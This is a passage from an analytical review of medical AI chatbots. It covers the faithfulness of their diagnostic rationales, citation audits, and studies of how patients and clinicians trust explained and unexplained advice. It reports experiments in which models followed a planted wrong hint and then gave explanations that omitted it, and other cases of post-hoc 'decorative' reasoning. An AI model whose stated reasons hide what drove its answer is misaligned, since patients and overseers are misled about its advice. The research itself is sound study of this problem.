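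These percentages may overstate how many of the stated reasons went unused, because a reason can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose that reflux and a rival disease start at even odds, and that three independent findings each triple the odds of reflux. Together they raise the odds to 27 to 1. Deleting any one of them still leaves odds of 9 to 1, so the diagnosis doesn't change, and the test would wrongly count all three findings as unused.

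In a result that Bolla and colleagues call a paradox, deleting a cited concept changed the answer 39.8% of the time when the original answer was wrong, but only 21.2% of the time when it was correct. They suspect that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. The difference could also arise because several findings often support a correct diagnosis, so it stays the same when one is deleted, whereas a shaky answer may change after almost any edit. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since the models did not always repeat their answer to an unedited question.

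Afolabi and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, which would suggest that the cited passages did more harm than good. For ChatGPT-5, the figures imply that deletions corrected about a third of the 8 wrong answers and spoiled about 5% of the 92 right ones, so they spoiled more answers than they corrected. Accuracy fell slightly in all three models.

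### Planting a hint

A planted hint gives clearer evidence because the researchers know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues asked the models the same 100 questions with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where option B was wrong. They compared the models' answers with and without the hint, and searched the explanations for any mention of it.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Explanation mentioned the hint |
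|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

The models had some reason to follow the hint, since the prompt presented it as fact. In most cases the model had chosen a different option without the hint, so the hint determined its answer. An explanation that cites the patient's symptoms and omits the hint therefore misreports why the model gave that answer. Claude mentioned the hint far more often than the other models but followed it about as often as they did, so mentioning it did not protect Claude from error.

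A subtler cue had almost no effect. The models saw three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then a question with a different correct answer. They chose B in 1% to 2% of cases. Earlier models were susceptible to this kind of pattern, so a weakness in one generation of models may not persist in the next.

People who consult a chatbot often supply hints of their own. The reflux patient might have added that a relative who is a nurse was sure it was reflux. If this remark decided the diagnosis but the reply cited only the burning and the abdominal pain, the patient would take the reply for an independent second opinion when it partly repeated the relative's. The experiment used only blunt hints, but in the ChatGPT Health test a friend's reassurance was enough to shift some borderline recommendations.

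### Altering the reasoning itself

Researchers can also change the written reasoning and leave the case as it is. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, the team removed the final answer from a model's written steps, then cut the text short, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, added a neutral sentence or swapped two steps. The model then continued from the altered text. If its answers had depended on those steps, accuracy should have dropped.

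The median change in score across fourteen models was about zero, and eleven of them changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 85% both before and after. The team also had nine of the models answer without writing their reasoning. The median model did about as well as before, and three did more than ten points better.

However, the models could still see the question, so they could solve it again and ignore the damaged steps. The experiment shows that these models did not need their written steps for these questions, but intact steps may still have influenced the answers. Multiple-choice questions may also be a poor test of whether reasoning affects answers, because a model can often recognise the right option at once. If a model could solve a problem only by writing out intermediate results, those results would have to affect its answer. Bolla and colleagues' data hint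 at this, since cited concepts changed the answer more often on hard questions, but only 23 questions were hard.

### Looking inside the model

All these experiments examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internal activity of three small models with publicly downloadable weights: two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They wanted to know why the answer format alters triage advice, as it did markedly in the asthma case.

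The team gave the models the 60 cases used to test ChatGPT Health, rewritten in a patient's words. Each case appeared once with a request to choose one of four letters and once without. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of "features", each tending to respond to one kind of content. By comparing medical with non-medical text, they picked out three features in each model that respond to medical content.

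These medical features were active while the models processed the case, in both formats. At the last position before the answer letter, they were inactive in all 60 cases in all three models. The team also calculated how much each active feature directly raised or lowered the scores of the four letters. In the two Gemma models, features that responded most strongly to the answer instructions accounted for more than 91% of this direct effect, and the three medical features accounted for none.

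The study does not show that the models ignored the patient when choosing. The three features only distinguish medical text from other text, and a network can carry information about a patient forward in another form. A second tool, which describes a network's activity in words, still detected medical content at the decision point in the larger Gemma model, though this content was secondary to the multiple-choice format.

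The team also trained a simple classifier to detect emergencies from the internal activity. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Score while processing the case | Score just before the letter | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 82% |
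| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 75% |

In Qwen, the classifier could detect almost nothing about urgency just before the letter, yet the model chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases. Guessing would give about 38%, since half the cases had two acceptable letters. The model must have used the case in a way the classifier could not detect.

The team also did not find a feature that controlled the answer. When they switched off or adjusted features linked to the answer format in the smallest model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. They describe their results as correlates of the format effect and leave its causes open. The experiment did not involve written rationales, so it bears on them only indirectly. A model can encode that a case is urgent without that information having a matching influence on its answer. Even proof that a model had encoded a finding would therefore not show that a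 rationale citing it was faithful.

### Reasons written for a known diagnosis

Sometimes the way a dataset was built shows, without an experiment, that the reasons were written after the diagnosis. *EarlyDx*, a collection of 154,834 emergency department visits published in July 2026 by Li, Guo and colleagues, includes rationales that a language model wrote after receiving the recorded diagnoses. Under its instructions, the model's reasoning "must converge to these", each diagnosis was to appear as a conclusion at the end, and no sentence was to begin with the name of the diagnosis. The resulting rationales read as if a doctor had worked from the findings to a diagnosis.

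A clinician reviewed 1,000 of these rationales. The diagnoses were correct by design, so the clinician judged only the reasoning, and found it acceptable in 76% of the rationales but fully sound in fewer than a third. A common fault was substituting a long-standing disease for the problem that had brought the patient to hospital. Another rationale went from a 74-year-old's breathlessness and chronic lung disease to a diagnosis of heart failure and anaemia without citing a heart scan or blood count. Li and colleagues warn users not to treat the rationales as evidence of how a model reasons.

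They also tested whether learning to write such rationales made a model better at diagnosis. They trained two-billion and four-billion-parameter versions of the same model either to give only the diagnoses or to write a rationale first. The table gives F1 scores for the lists of diagnoses, where 100 is a perfect list.

| Model size | Records available up to | Diagnoses only | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
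| 2 billion | Admission | 43.4 | 28.7 |
| 2 billion | 6 hours later | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| 2 billion | 24 hours later | 49.8 | 33.5 |
| 4 billion | Admission | 44.6 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 6 hours later | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| 4 billion | 24 hours later | 50.2 | 47.6 |

Writing a rationale lowered the score in all six comparisons, though much less in the larger model. Li and colleagues expect larger models to recover nearly all of the loss. That is plausible, but they trained only two small models, which is too few to establish a trend.

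The team also compared one of the trained model's rationales with a clinician's for a patient with asthma and chronic lung disease. Both gave the right diagnosis. The clinician used 70 words, noted that the ECG suggested a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, and asked for a blood test to check. The model's rationale was about 200 words long but contained less of a diagnostic basis, with no mention of another possible diagnosis or a next step.

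### Whether the sources support the statements

Many systems now support their replies with references, which seem easier to verify than a model's reasons because a reader can open the cited page. Several audits have checked such references, mostly using language models as judges.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews for the riskiest questions were the most likely to cite nothing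 (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for the least risky).

Real references that do not fit the statements they are cited for have become a bigger problem than invented ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports an audit of 4,649 genuine references that three models gave in answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the statement in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

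A stricter design requires the system to quote its source word for word, so readers need not search a long document. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. Most of Claude's shortfall came from quotations that covered only part of a claim. When the team searched the same guideline sections for better passages, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported most of its claims, but readers could not have confirmed many of them from the quotations shown.

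References can be unfaithful too. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that van Dort and Heuss traced the process inside a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A model can thus write a sentence from memory and attach a reference that happens to agree with it. This matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether the sentence is true, provided the reference does support it.

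Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements. An overview can give a patient bad advice by faithfully reporting a page that is poor or answers a different question, and it can give sound advice with a careless citation.

### Whether a checkable rationale is enough

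If readers can judge a reference without knowing how the system chose it, perhaps they can judge its stated reasons the same way. Xu, Gao and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what drove the answer. They note that even decorative reasoning may help a reader audit the answer.

A colleague can check a doctor's reasons even if the doctor recognised the disease at a glance. This check is weaker than checking a mathematical proof, which can be accepted without asking how its author found it because a valid proof guarantees its conclusion. Every reason given for a diagnosis can be true and the diagnosis still wrong, because another finding may outweigh them. Suppose a rationale cites findings that together multiply the odds of reflux by 6, but omits one that multiplies them by 0.1. A reader who starts from even odds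 and checks each stated reason will find no error and arrive at odds of 6 to 1 in favour of reflux. With the omitted finding included, the odds are 0.6 to 1, which is slightly against it.

Readers can most easily check what a rationale contains, and they can do so whether or not the rationale is faithful. The reflux patient, who told the doctor they had not noticed any acid reflux, would immediately spot the error if a reply cited it as a symptom. A careful reader could also object that chronic lung disease is not evidence of anaemia, and anyone who opened the cited pages could see that none of them advises keeping the child awake. Patients would find false medical claims harder to catch, but they could look them up or ask a pharmacist.

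Omissions are harder to notice because, as with the carbon dioxide level in the asthma replies, readers must already know that a finding is important to see that it is missing. Systems often leave evidence out even when someone asks for all of it. In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), Wang, Zhao and Zhao gave four models a patient's entire history and asked which earlier findings supported a later diagnosis. The models produced exactly the right list for only 19% to 28% of the 53 questions. The scoring was strict, since one missing or extra finding made the whole list wrong, but one missing finding can also change a diagnosis.

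Some readers may notice when a reply gives a symptom the wrong weight as evidence. If a reply lists a tight chest as a sign of reflux, for example, a clinician may know that it points about as strongly to heart disease. Most patients would have to take the claim on trust. The system's stated confidence would not help them, because it barely differs between right and wrong answers.

Checking the stated reasons also fails to reveal influences they leave out. When a planted hint decides the answer, the symptoms in the explanation may all be real and relevant, but the model has selected them to fit an answer it reached because of the hint. For a single patient, this is tolerable if the reader knows enough to weigh the whole case independently, though such a reader has the least need for the system.

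Faithfulness matters more to people who judge the system across many patients. Suppose hospital staff read a hundred rationales that all cite symptoms and test results, and conclude that a patient's age and sex do not affect the advice. If the rationales are unfaithful, the next patient with signs of sepsis may still get a non-urgent answer because of their age. The staff would have to change the age in test cases and compare the answers to detect this.

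## How patients judge replies with and without reasons

Patients can check only some of the reasons in a reply, but reasons may make a reply easier to accept even for people who check none. Xu and colleagues assumed something like this when they wrote that people find it hard to accept replies without a diagnostic basis. Several experiments with members of the public are relevant to this claim, and one tests it almost directly.

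### The same diagnosis with and without an explanation

Guo and Chen (2025) ran that experiment in November 2023 and describe it in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*. They asked 249 undergraduates to imagine feeling unwell and seeking advice online. Each student read a text conversation that led to a diagnosis of either heart disease or AIDS, with treatment options. Depending on their group, students learned that the adviser was an AI, an AI working with a doctor, or a human doctor. For each disease, all groups read the same diagnosis and treatment.

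The students first read a short version without reasons, then a longer version with an explanation. The explanation covered four things:

- the symptoms needed to confirm the condition
- the diseases that could explain the symptoms, and why the adviser chose this one
- the treatment options, with a recommendation
- how well the relevant medicines work

The first two items make up most of a diagnostic basis. The others mainly concern treatment, and a patient might welcome them without caring how the adviser reached the diagnosis.

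After each version, the students gave ratings from 1 to 7. The willingness score also covers whether they would consult the adviser again.

| Rating | Without explanation | With explanation | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the adviser | 4.20 | 5.12 | 0.08 |
| Credibility of the message | 4.26 | 4.97 | 0.06 |
| Willingness to accept and follow the advice | 4.07 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
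| Empathy of the adviser | 3.36 | 4.77 | 0.08 |
| Optimism after the consultation | 3.07 | 4.24 | 0.06 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the explanation, after excluding variation due to the other factors. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect.

The results support a mild form of the claim. The students trusted the explained diagnosis more and said they would be more willing to act on it. But they still rated the unexplained one slightly above the middle of the scale, both for its credibility and for their willingness to follow it.

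The explanation raised the ratings of all three kinds of adviser. Guo and Chen had expected patients to need explanations more when AI was more involved, but empathy was the only rating for which they report that the effect depended on the adviser. The human doctor's empathy rating rose most, to 5.08 with an explanation, compared with 4.59 for the AI. These results lend some support to the original claim's assumption that patients respond to software much as they do to a doctor. They also suggest that missing reasons are a problem for medical advice in general.

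Students were still more willing to follow the human doctor's advice than the AI's, with average ratings of 4.78 and 4.34 across both versions. That gap is about half as large as the gain from adding an explanation, but the gain is less reliable. Guo and Chen assigned students to advisers at random but showed everyone the version without an explanation first. The ratings might have risen on a second reading anyway, or because the second conversation was longer. The first questionnaire also asked whether the adviser had explained the diagnosis, so students could have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

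The students' average age was under 19, and none was consulting anyone about a real illness. Guo and Chen acknowledge that people at real risk of AIDS might react differently. "Willingness" was also only a stated intention, since the students had no treatment to take or refuse.

### Trust in inaccurate replies

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025, *NEJM AI*) tested how people reacted to short answers that an early language model gave to medical questions. If people found replies without reasons hard to accept, they should have been wary of these answers. The study first appeared in 2024 as a preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*.

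The team took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the online platform HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The team classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. An answer with three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" counted as low accuracy, although no physician had called it wrong.

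About 300 people took part in three experiments, but the main comparison of trust includes 96 of them. Each read ten questions with answers and did not know who or what had written the answers.

| | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
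| Understood the answer, 1 to 5 | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice, with no statistically significant difference.

The answers averaged only 40 to 47 words, which left little room for a diagnostic basis. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied in one sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described how a tube between the ribs drains it. Shekar and colleagues found that people can place considerable trust in short answers, including poor ones, but they did not compare answers with and without reasons, so their results cannot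 show whether reasons would have raised trust further.

Ease of reading may have mattered more. Participants found GPT-3's answers clearly easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which were hurried and full of typos. More carefully written answers from doctors might have done better.

The experiment also provides little evidence about trust in machines specifically. When the team asked participants what they would do next, it told them to imagine they had asked their own doctor the question. In a separate experiment, labels naming the source made little difference overall, though people trusted high-accuracy answers more when these were labelled as written by a doctor.

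GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models give poor advice far less often. But the finding is about whether readers notice poor advice, and there is no obvious reason a layperson would notice mistakes more easily when they are rarer and the replies are more fluent.

The claim that patients generally withhold trust from replies without reasons is therefore hard to maintain. Both experiments are compatible with the weaker claim that reasons add to whatever trust people already have. However, more trust would have harmed the people who read low-accuracy answers.

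High ratings also do not guarantee that people will use the advice, since they may overlook the relevant part, as some participants did in the study by Bean and colleagues.

### One sentence of explanation

Commercial symptom checkers, which ask about symptoms and suggest possible causes, usually have less space for reasons than Guo and Chen used. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) looked at ten products for *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* and found that the typical explanation was a single sentence. They then tested whether such a sentence affects trust.

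They showed 750 healthy people in the United Kingdom a video, about three minutes long, of a chatbot consultation. It ended in a diagnosis of either migraine or temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head that few people have heard of. Participants saw one of four endings. For temporal arteritis these were:

| Type of explanation | What the chatbot added |
|---|---|
| Symptoms used | Severe pain at the temples and a painful scalp and jaw had led it to this diagnosis |
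| Other patients | 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis |
| What would change the diagnosis | "If your scalp and jaw didn't hurt, I'd have suggested you had a Migraine." |
| None | Nothing |

The sentence about what would change the diagnosis briefly gives three parts of a diagnostic basis: two findings, another disease, and an indication that the findings were used to choose between the diagnosis and that disease. The number of other patients gives no reason that a reader could check against the symptoms.

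The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for either disease. For temporal arteritis, a combined test came closer to significance (p = 0.09), but separate tests of people's faith in the explanation and their understanding of it showed no significant difference. Woodcock and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanation types produce significantly different levels of trust when people know less about a disease, which these results do not support.

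Explanations may have an effect that this study did not detect. The team had aimed for 200 people per group, but the comparisons within each disease had only about 90 to 95. The contrast between groups was also slight. One sentence in a three-minute video is easy to miss, and even the group without an explanation received information about the disease and advice on when to see a doctor. Each participant saw only one version, so reading order could not have produced a difference, whereas it could have in Guo and Chen's experiment.

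People can evidently feel that they do not understand a diagnosis very well and still believe it about as much as one they do understand. Among people who saw no explanation, those who watched the migraine video reported much better understanding than those who watched the temporal arteritis video (0.22 against −0.20, on a scale centred on zero), but their faith hardly differed (0.04 against −0.04).

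### The label and the reader's own expectations

People often react to the name of the source before they consider any reasons. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) isolated this reaction in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. Across two experiments with 2,280 people, they attributed identical advice to a doctor, a chatbot, or both together. The advice covered four cases, including one about reflux disease. ChatGPT drafted all the replies, and a physician checked and edited them.

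In the first experiment, people rated the advice as less reliable when they thought it came from a chatbot, but the effect was small (0.28 standard deviations). Saying a doctor had also been involved did not raise the ratings. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice they thought came partly or wholly from AI. The stated source did not change how easy they found the advice to understand, so lack of clarity cannot explain the lower trust.

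At the end of their second experiment, Reis and colleagues also let participants save a link to the service that had supposedly written the replies. Participants didn't know the link was fictitious. Of those who thought a doctor had answered, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% for the chatbot and 22.9% for the two together. The differences were not significant. Saving a link takes far less commitment than following medical advice, but the result suggests that lower ratings don't necessarily mean people will avoid a system.

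*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1,276 adults also rated doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathic when told that the doctors used AI. The average trustworthiness rating fell from 3.88 to 3.62 for a doctor who used AI for diagnosis, and almost as much, to 3.66, for one who used it only for administration. Administrative software produces no diagnosis to explain, so at least part of this distrust is not caused by missing reasons.

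In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) compared how the labelled source of health advice and the advice itself affect credibility. They surveyed 1,502 adults in the United States in July 2025. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 on average when it was labelled as coming from a human nurse, 3.21 when the label was ChatGPT and 3.13 when it was a specialised "AI nurse". Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46, and accurate advice that went against them scored 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the two AI sources.

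In one scenario, a person had chest discomfort. The expected advice was to go to the emergency department, and the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux, because the person's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Readers marked down the unexpected advice by 0.48 points, compared with 0.20 in a scenario about diet and cholesterol. They were wrong to mark it down, since the researchers had written the advice to be accurate. But the same suspicion could have protected the patient with the tight chest, because nobody had checked that patient's heart.

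Landrum and colleagues suggest that unexpected advice may need more explanation, especially when the stakes are high. This is plausible, but they did not vary the amount of explanation. Their results show that people bring their own ideas about what good advice looks like. People would probably accept a wrong reply that fits those ideas more readily than a correct one that does not.

People may also be more tolerant of a doctor who gives no reasons because they think they know how doctors reason. Cadario and colleagues offered this explanation in 2021 for people's reluctance to use medical AI. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust* sets out the argument. Doctors sometimes cannot say how they reached a diagnosis, so their decisions can be as opaque as a computer's. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, especially others who resemble them. They therefore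 feel that they understand a doctor's decision when they do not, and are more aware that they do not understand an algorithm's.

If this were the main reason for preferring doctors, an explanation should help AI more than it helps a doctor, because it would fill a gap that people notice only in AI. Guo and Chen found no sign of this larger benefit for AI in their credibility ratings. However, their explanations concerned the symptoms and the disease, so they might not have changed how well people felt they understood the algorithm.

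Participants in the interview study *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* disagreed about whether it matters to understand an AI's decisions. Some wanted a brief explanation or the chance to ask where the data came from, while others were content to rely on their doctor's judgement and on regulation. Someone who consults a chatbot alone has no doctor's judgement to rely on.

### People who already use chatbots

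Studies of actual users avoid the problem of imagined illness, but most depend on what people remember and choose to report.

Alzghaibi (2026) surveyed 475 people with diabetes or high blood pressure in Saudi Arabia for *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*. About 45% agreed that they trusted the medical information a chatbot gave them, but 67% were comfortable relying on it alongside professional care. So at least a fifth were comfortable relying on information they did not say they trusted. This may be reasonable, since a doctor could correct a mistake. The survey recorded attitudes, and its participants came from online support groups, whose members may be unusually used to seeking advice online.

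Similar mixed feelings appear in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, for which Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 patients at an oncology clinic in Türkiye. One woman uploaded her biopsy report to a chatbot because she could not understand the medical terms, and learned from its reply that she had cancer. She acted on the reply by making an appointment with her doctor, though she said in the same interview that AI "can't be trusted directly".

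These patients mostly judged a chatbot by whether it agreed with their doctor. A 34-year-old woman with breast cancer began to consult AI more after her doctor gave her much the same information as the AI at several appointments, though she still trusted the doctor more. Patients trusted a chatbot less when it gave different answers to the same question, or when they did not know what sources it had used. The complaint about sources is the closest these interviews come to the original claim. But agreement with a doctor seems to have mattered more, and patients can notice agreement without seeing any reasons.

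Alemdar and colleagues acknowledge that some participants were patients of the oncologist who interviewed them. The team tried to reduce the pressure this created, but patients may still have been reluctant to say that they trusted a chatbot more than a doctor. Everyone interviewed had used a chatbot since their diagnosis, so the study could not measure how many other patients avoided chatbots because they distrusted them.

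Chatbots can also supply reasons that a doctor left out. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes this, based on 48 interviews and a survey of 546 people in China. Some patients left a short consultation without understanding why the doctor had recommended a test or a medicine, and asked a chatbot to explain. Several then became less suspicious that the doctor was overprescribing. However, the chatbot could not know what the doctor had thought, so its explanation may have been plausible but different from the doctor's own reasons.

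Disagreement with a chatbot could instead lower a patient's trust in a physician. When one participant had radiating pain, a chatbot suggested shingles. A physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. After another physician confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, the participant trusted the first physician less but continued to seek doctors' opinions and treatment.

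In Ding and Wang's survey, people who said AI helped them understand their doctor's reasoning also tended to trust doctors more, with a correlation of 0.46. This does not show that the understanding produced the trust. All the main ratings correlated with one another, as they would if some people gave favourable answers to most questions. The survey included only people who had both used AI and seen a health professional in the previous six months. This excluded anyone who had consulted a chatbot instead of a doctor during that time, so the survey is poorly suited to finding out whether AI replaces doctors.

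A Penn State experiment, described in the university's announcement *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), tested the effect of agreement more directly. Researchers offered 135 adults an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. The chatbot recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, and a second AI then agreed or disagreed. Agreement made the recommendation more credible, while disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty and think the doctor lazier. Both effects occurred only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like.

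Participants could not independently tell which AI was right, so a wrong second opinion could presumably have lowered their view of the doctor as much as a correct one. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, recommends that doctors explain why an AI might disagree, for example because its data come mostly from patients of a different background. The reported results are about perceptions and do not show whether anyone refused the therapy after a disagreement.

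### Whether reasons help people reject wrong advice

Most of these studies measure whether people believe advice. To find out whether reasons improve appropriate reliance, researchers need to include some wrong advice and record what people decide.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) uses data from 2019. In the study, 4,302 online workers decided whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some saw only an AI's prediction, others also saw an explanation listing the words behind it, and a control group saw neither. For a report of a clear ear canal and a normal eardrum, for instance, the explanation listed "normal" and "clear".

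The explanations helped most when people would otherwise have been wrong. On sentences that the control group misjudged and the AI got right, the majority decision of three workers was correct in 88.9% of cases with an explanation and 76.4% without one. Genc and colleagues also report that explanations helped people abandon a mistaken first impression even when the AI was wrong.

That result is encouraging, but the task was unusually favourable to readers. They could see the whole sentence and check at once whether the words justified the prediction. The program was also simple enough for the researchers to identify the words that most influenced its prediction. A patient reading a chatbot's explanation has neither advantage, because important facts may be missing and the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the reply.

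Two other experiments on AI advice are less encouraging. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. When a wrong answer came with an explanation but no sources, participants were correct only 17.2% of the time, less often than without the explanation. They also became more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking fewer follow-up questions could be dangerous in a medical conversation, because one may bring out a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned.

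*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Appropriate reliance improved overall, but the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

Taken at face value, the two changes mean that an explanation adds 4.7 correct decisions for every 100 pieces of right advice and removes 2.3 for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. Appropriate reliance therefore improves whenever more than about a third of the advice is right (2.3 ÷ 7.0 = 0.33). If a system is mostly accurate, anything that makes people more likely to follow its advice, such as a more confident tone, would have a similar effect.

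None of these teams varied whether the reasons were correct while keeping the advice the same. Guo and Chen gave everyone the same explanation for each disease, and a physician had checked the explanations that Woodcock and colleagues used. In the radiology experiment, the predictions could be wrong, but the explanation always changed with the prediction. A test of the reasons themselves would need four kinds of reply, as in this invented example for the reflux patient:

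| | Correct reason | Incorrect reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice: have your heart checked today | A tight chest can come from the heart. | Reflux often turns into heart disease. |
| Unsound advice: take a reflux drug and wait | Burning is a typical symptom of reflux. | A tight chest never comes from the heart. |

Patients who weigh the reasons should follow the same advice less often when the reason is incorrect, while patients who respond only to the presence of a reason should follow it about equally often in both cases. The hardest case is unsound advice with a correct reason, as in the asthma replies. To learn how often patients accept such advice, researchers would have to record whether they chose to have their heart checked, because a patient could give a high trust rating after weighing the reason or after merely noticing that there was one.

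## How clinicians judge replies with and without reasons

Clinicians know enough medicine to check many of the reasons that patients must take on trust. They have told researchers for more than forty years that they want reasons, but experiments have produced mixed results on whether reasons improve their decisions.

### What clinicians say they want

Some years after MYCIN's developers gave it the WHY command, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians for *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (1981), asking what a computer consultant should be able to do. Eighty-five had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or worked in affiliated practices. They rated 15 demands from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table shows some of the results.

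| A computer consultant should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

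Physicians in the survey rated explanation highest of the 15 demands. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that such systems were unlikely to succeed in clinics, "regardless of the accuracy of their advice", until they met the highest-rated demands. But the two items on accuracy asked whether a program should never be wrong. A physician could reject that standard as unrealistic and still refuse to use a program that was often wrong. No item asked whether a program should be as accurate as a specialist, so the survey cannot show that physicians cared more about reasons than about accuracy. Nearly half of the physicians also had no experience with computers and were rating systems they had only imagined.

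The recommendations that follow the survey include making explanations "understandable and persuasive". A persuasive explanation is useful when the advice is right, but it can also lead a physician to accept wrong advice.

In recent interviews for *DiagLink*, one medical expert said that he follows progress in AI but rarely uses GPT at work, because he cannot rely on diagnoses without sufficient justification. This closely matches what Xu and colleagues claimed about clinicians, but it is one doctor's view, and the interview was about a system designed to supply that justification.

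Giving reasons may not be enough to satisfy a doctor. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments reviewed the cases of ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting and a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has psychological causes. For each case, the physicians read three short arguments built from the output of a statistical model. One gave two findings that supported the diagnosis, another listed the findings that would have led to a different diagnosis, and the third gave grounds for ruling out the alternatives.

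The physicians found the first kind of argument the easiest to understand and the most plausible. But when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague, most gave all three kinds low scores. They said in interviews that nobody had told them how reliable the system was or how uncertain each prediction was. The arguments contained a qualifier in Toulmin's sense, but it was always "most likely". The physicians also disliked receiving the same kinds of argument for easy and difficult cases. Some wanted more information, while others worried that more would overload them.

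Clinicians often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations, yet they gave low marks to the generated arguments that did the same. An explanation can apparently take the form doctors use among themselves but lack the detail needed to convince them.

### Four ways of presenting the reasons

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that physicians may disregard sound advice if they cannot understand the reasons for it. In the study, 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases that are easily confused, such as early cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation. They read each case for up to 90 seconds, then saw a diagnosis from a conversational AI, examined the explanation and chose one of three possible answers.

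The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, or ordinary text with the key evidence highlighted. The team also varied how often the system suggested a wrong diagnosis. Every doctor worked through five cases in each of the eight combinations.

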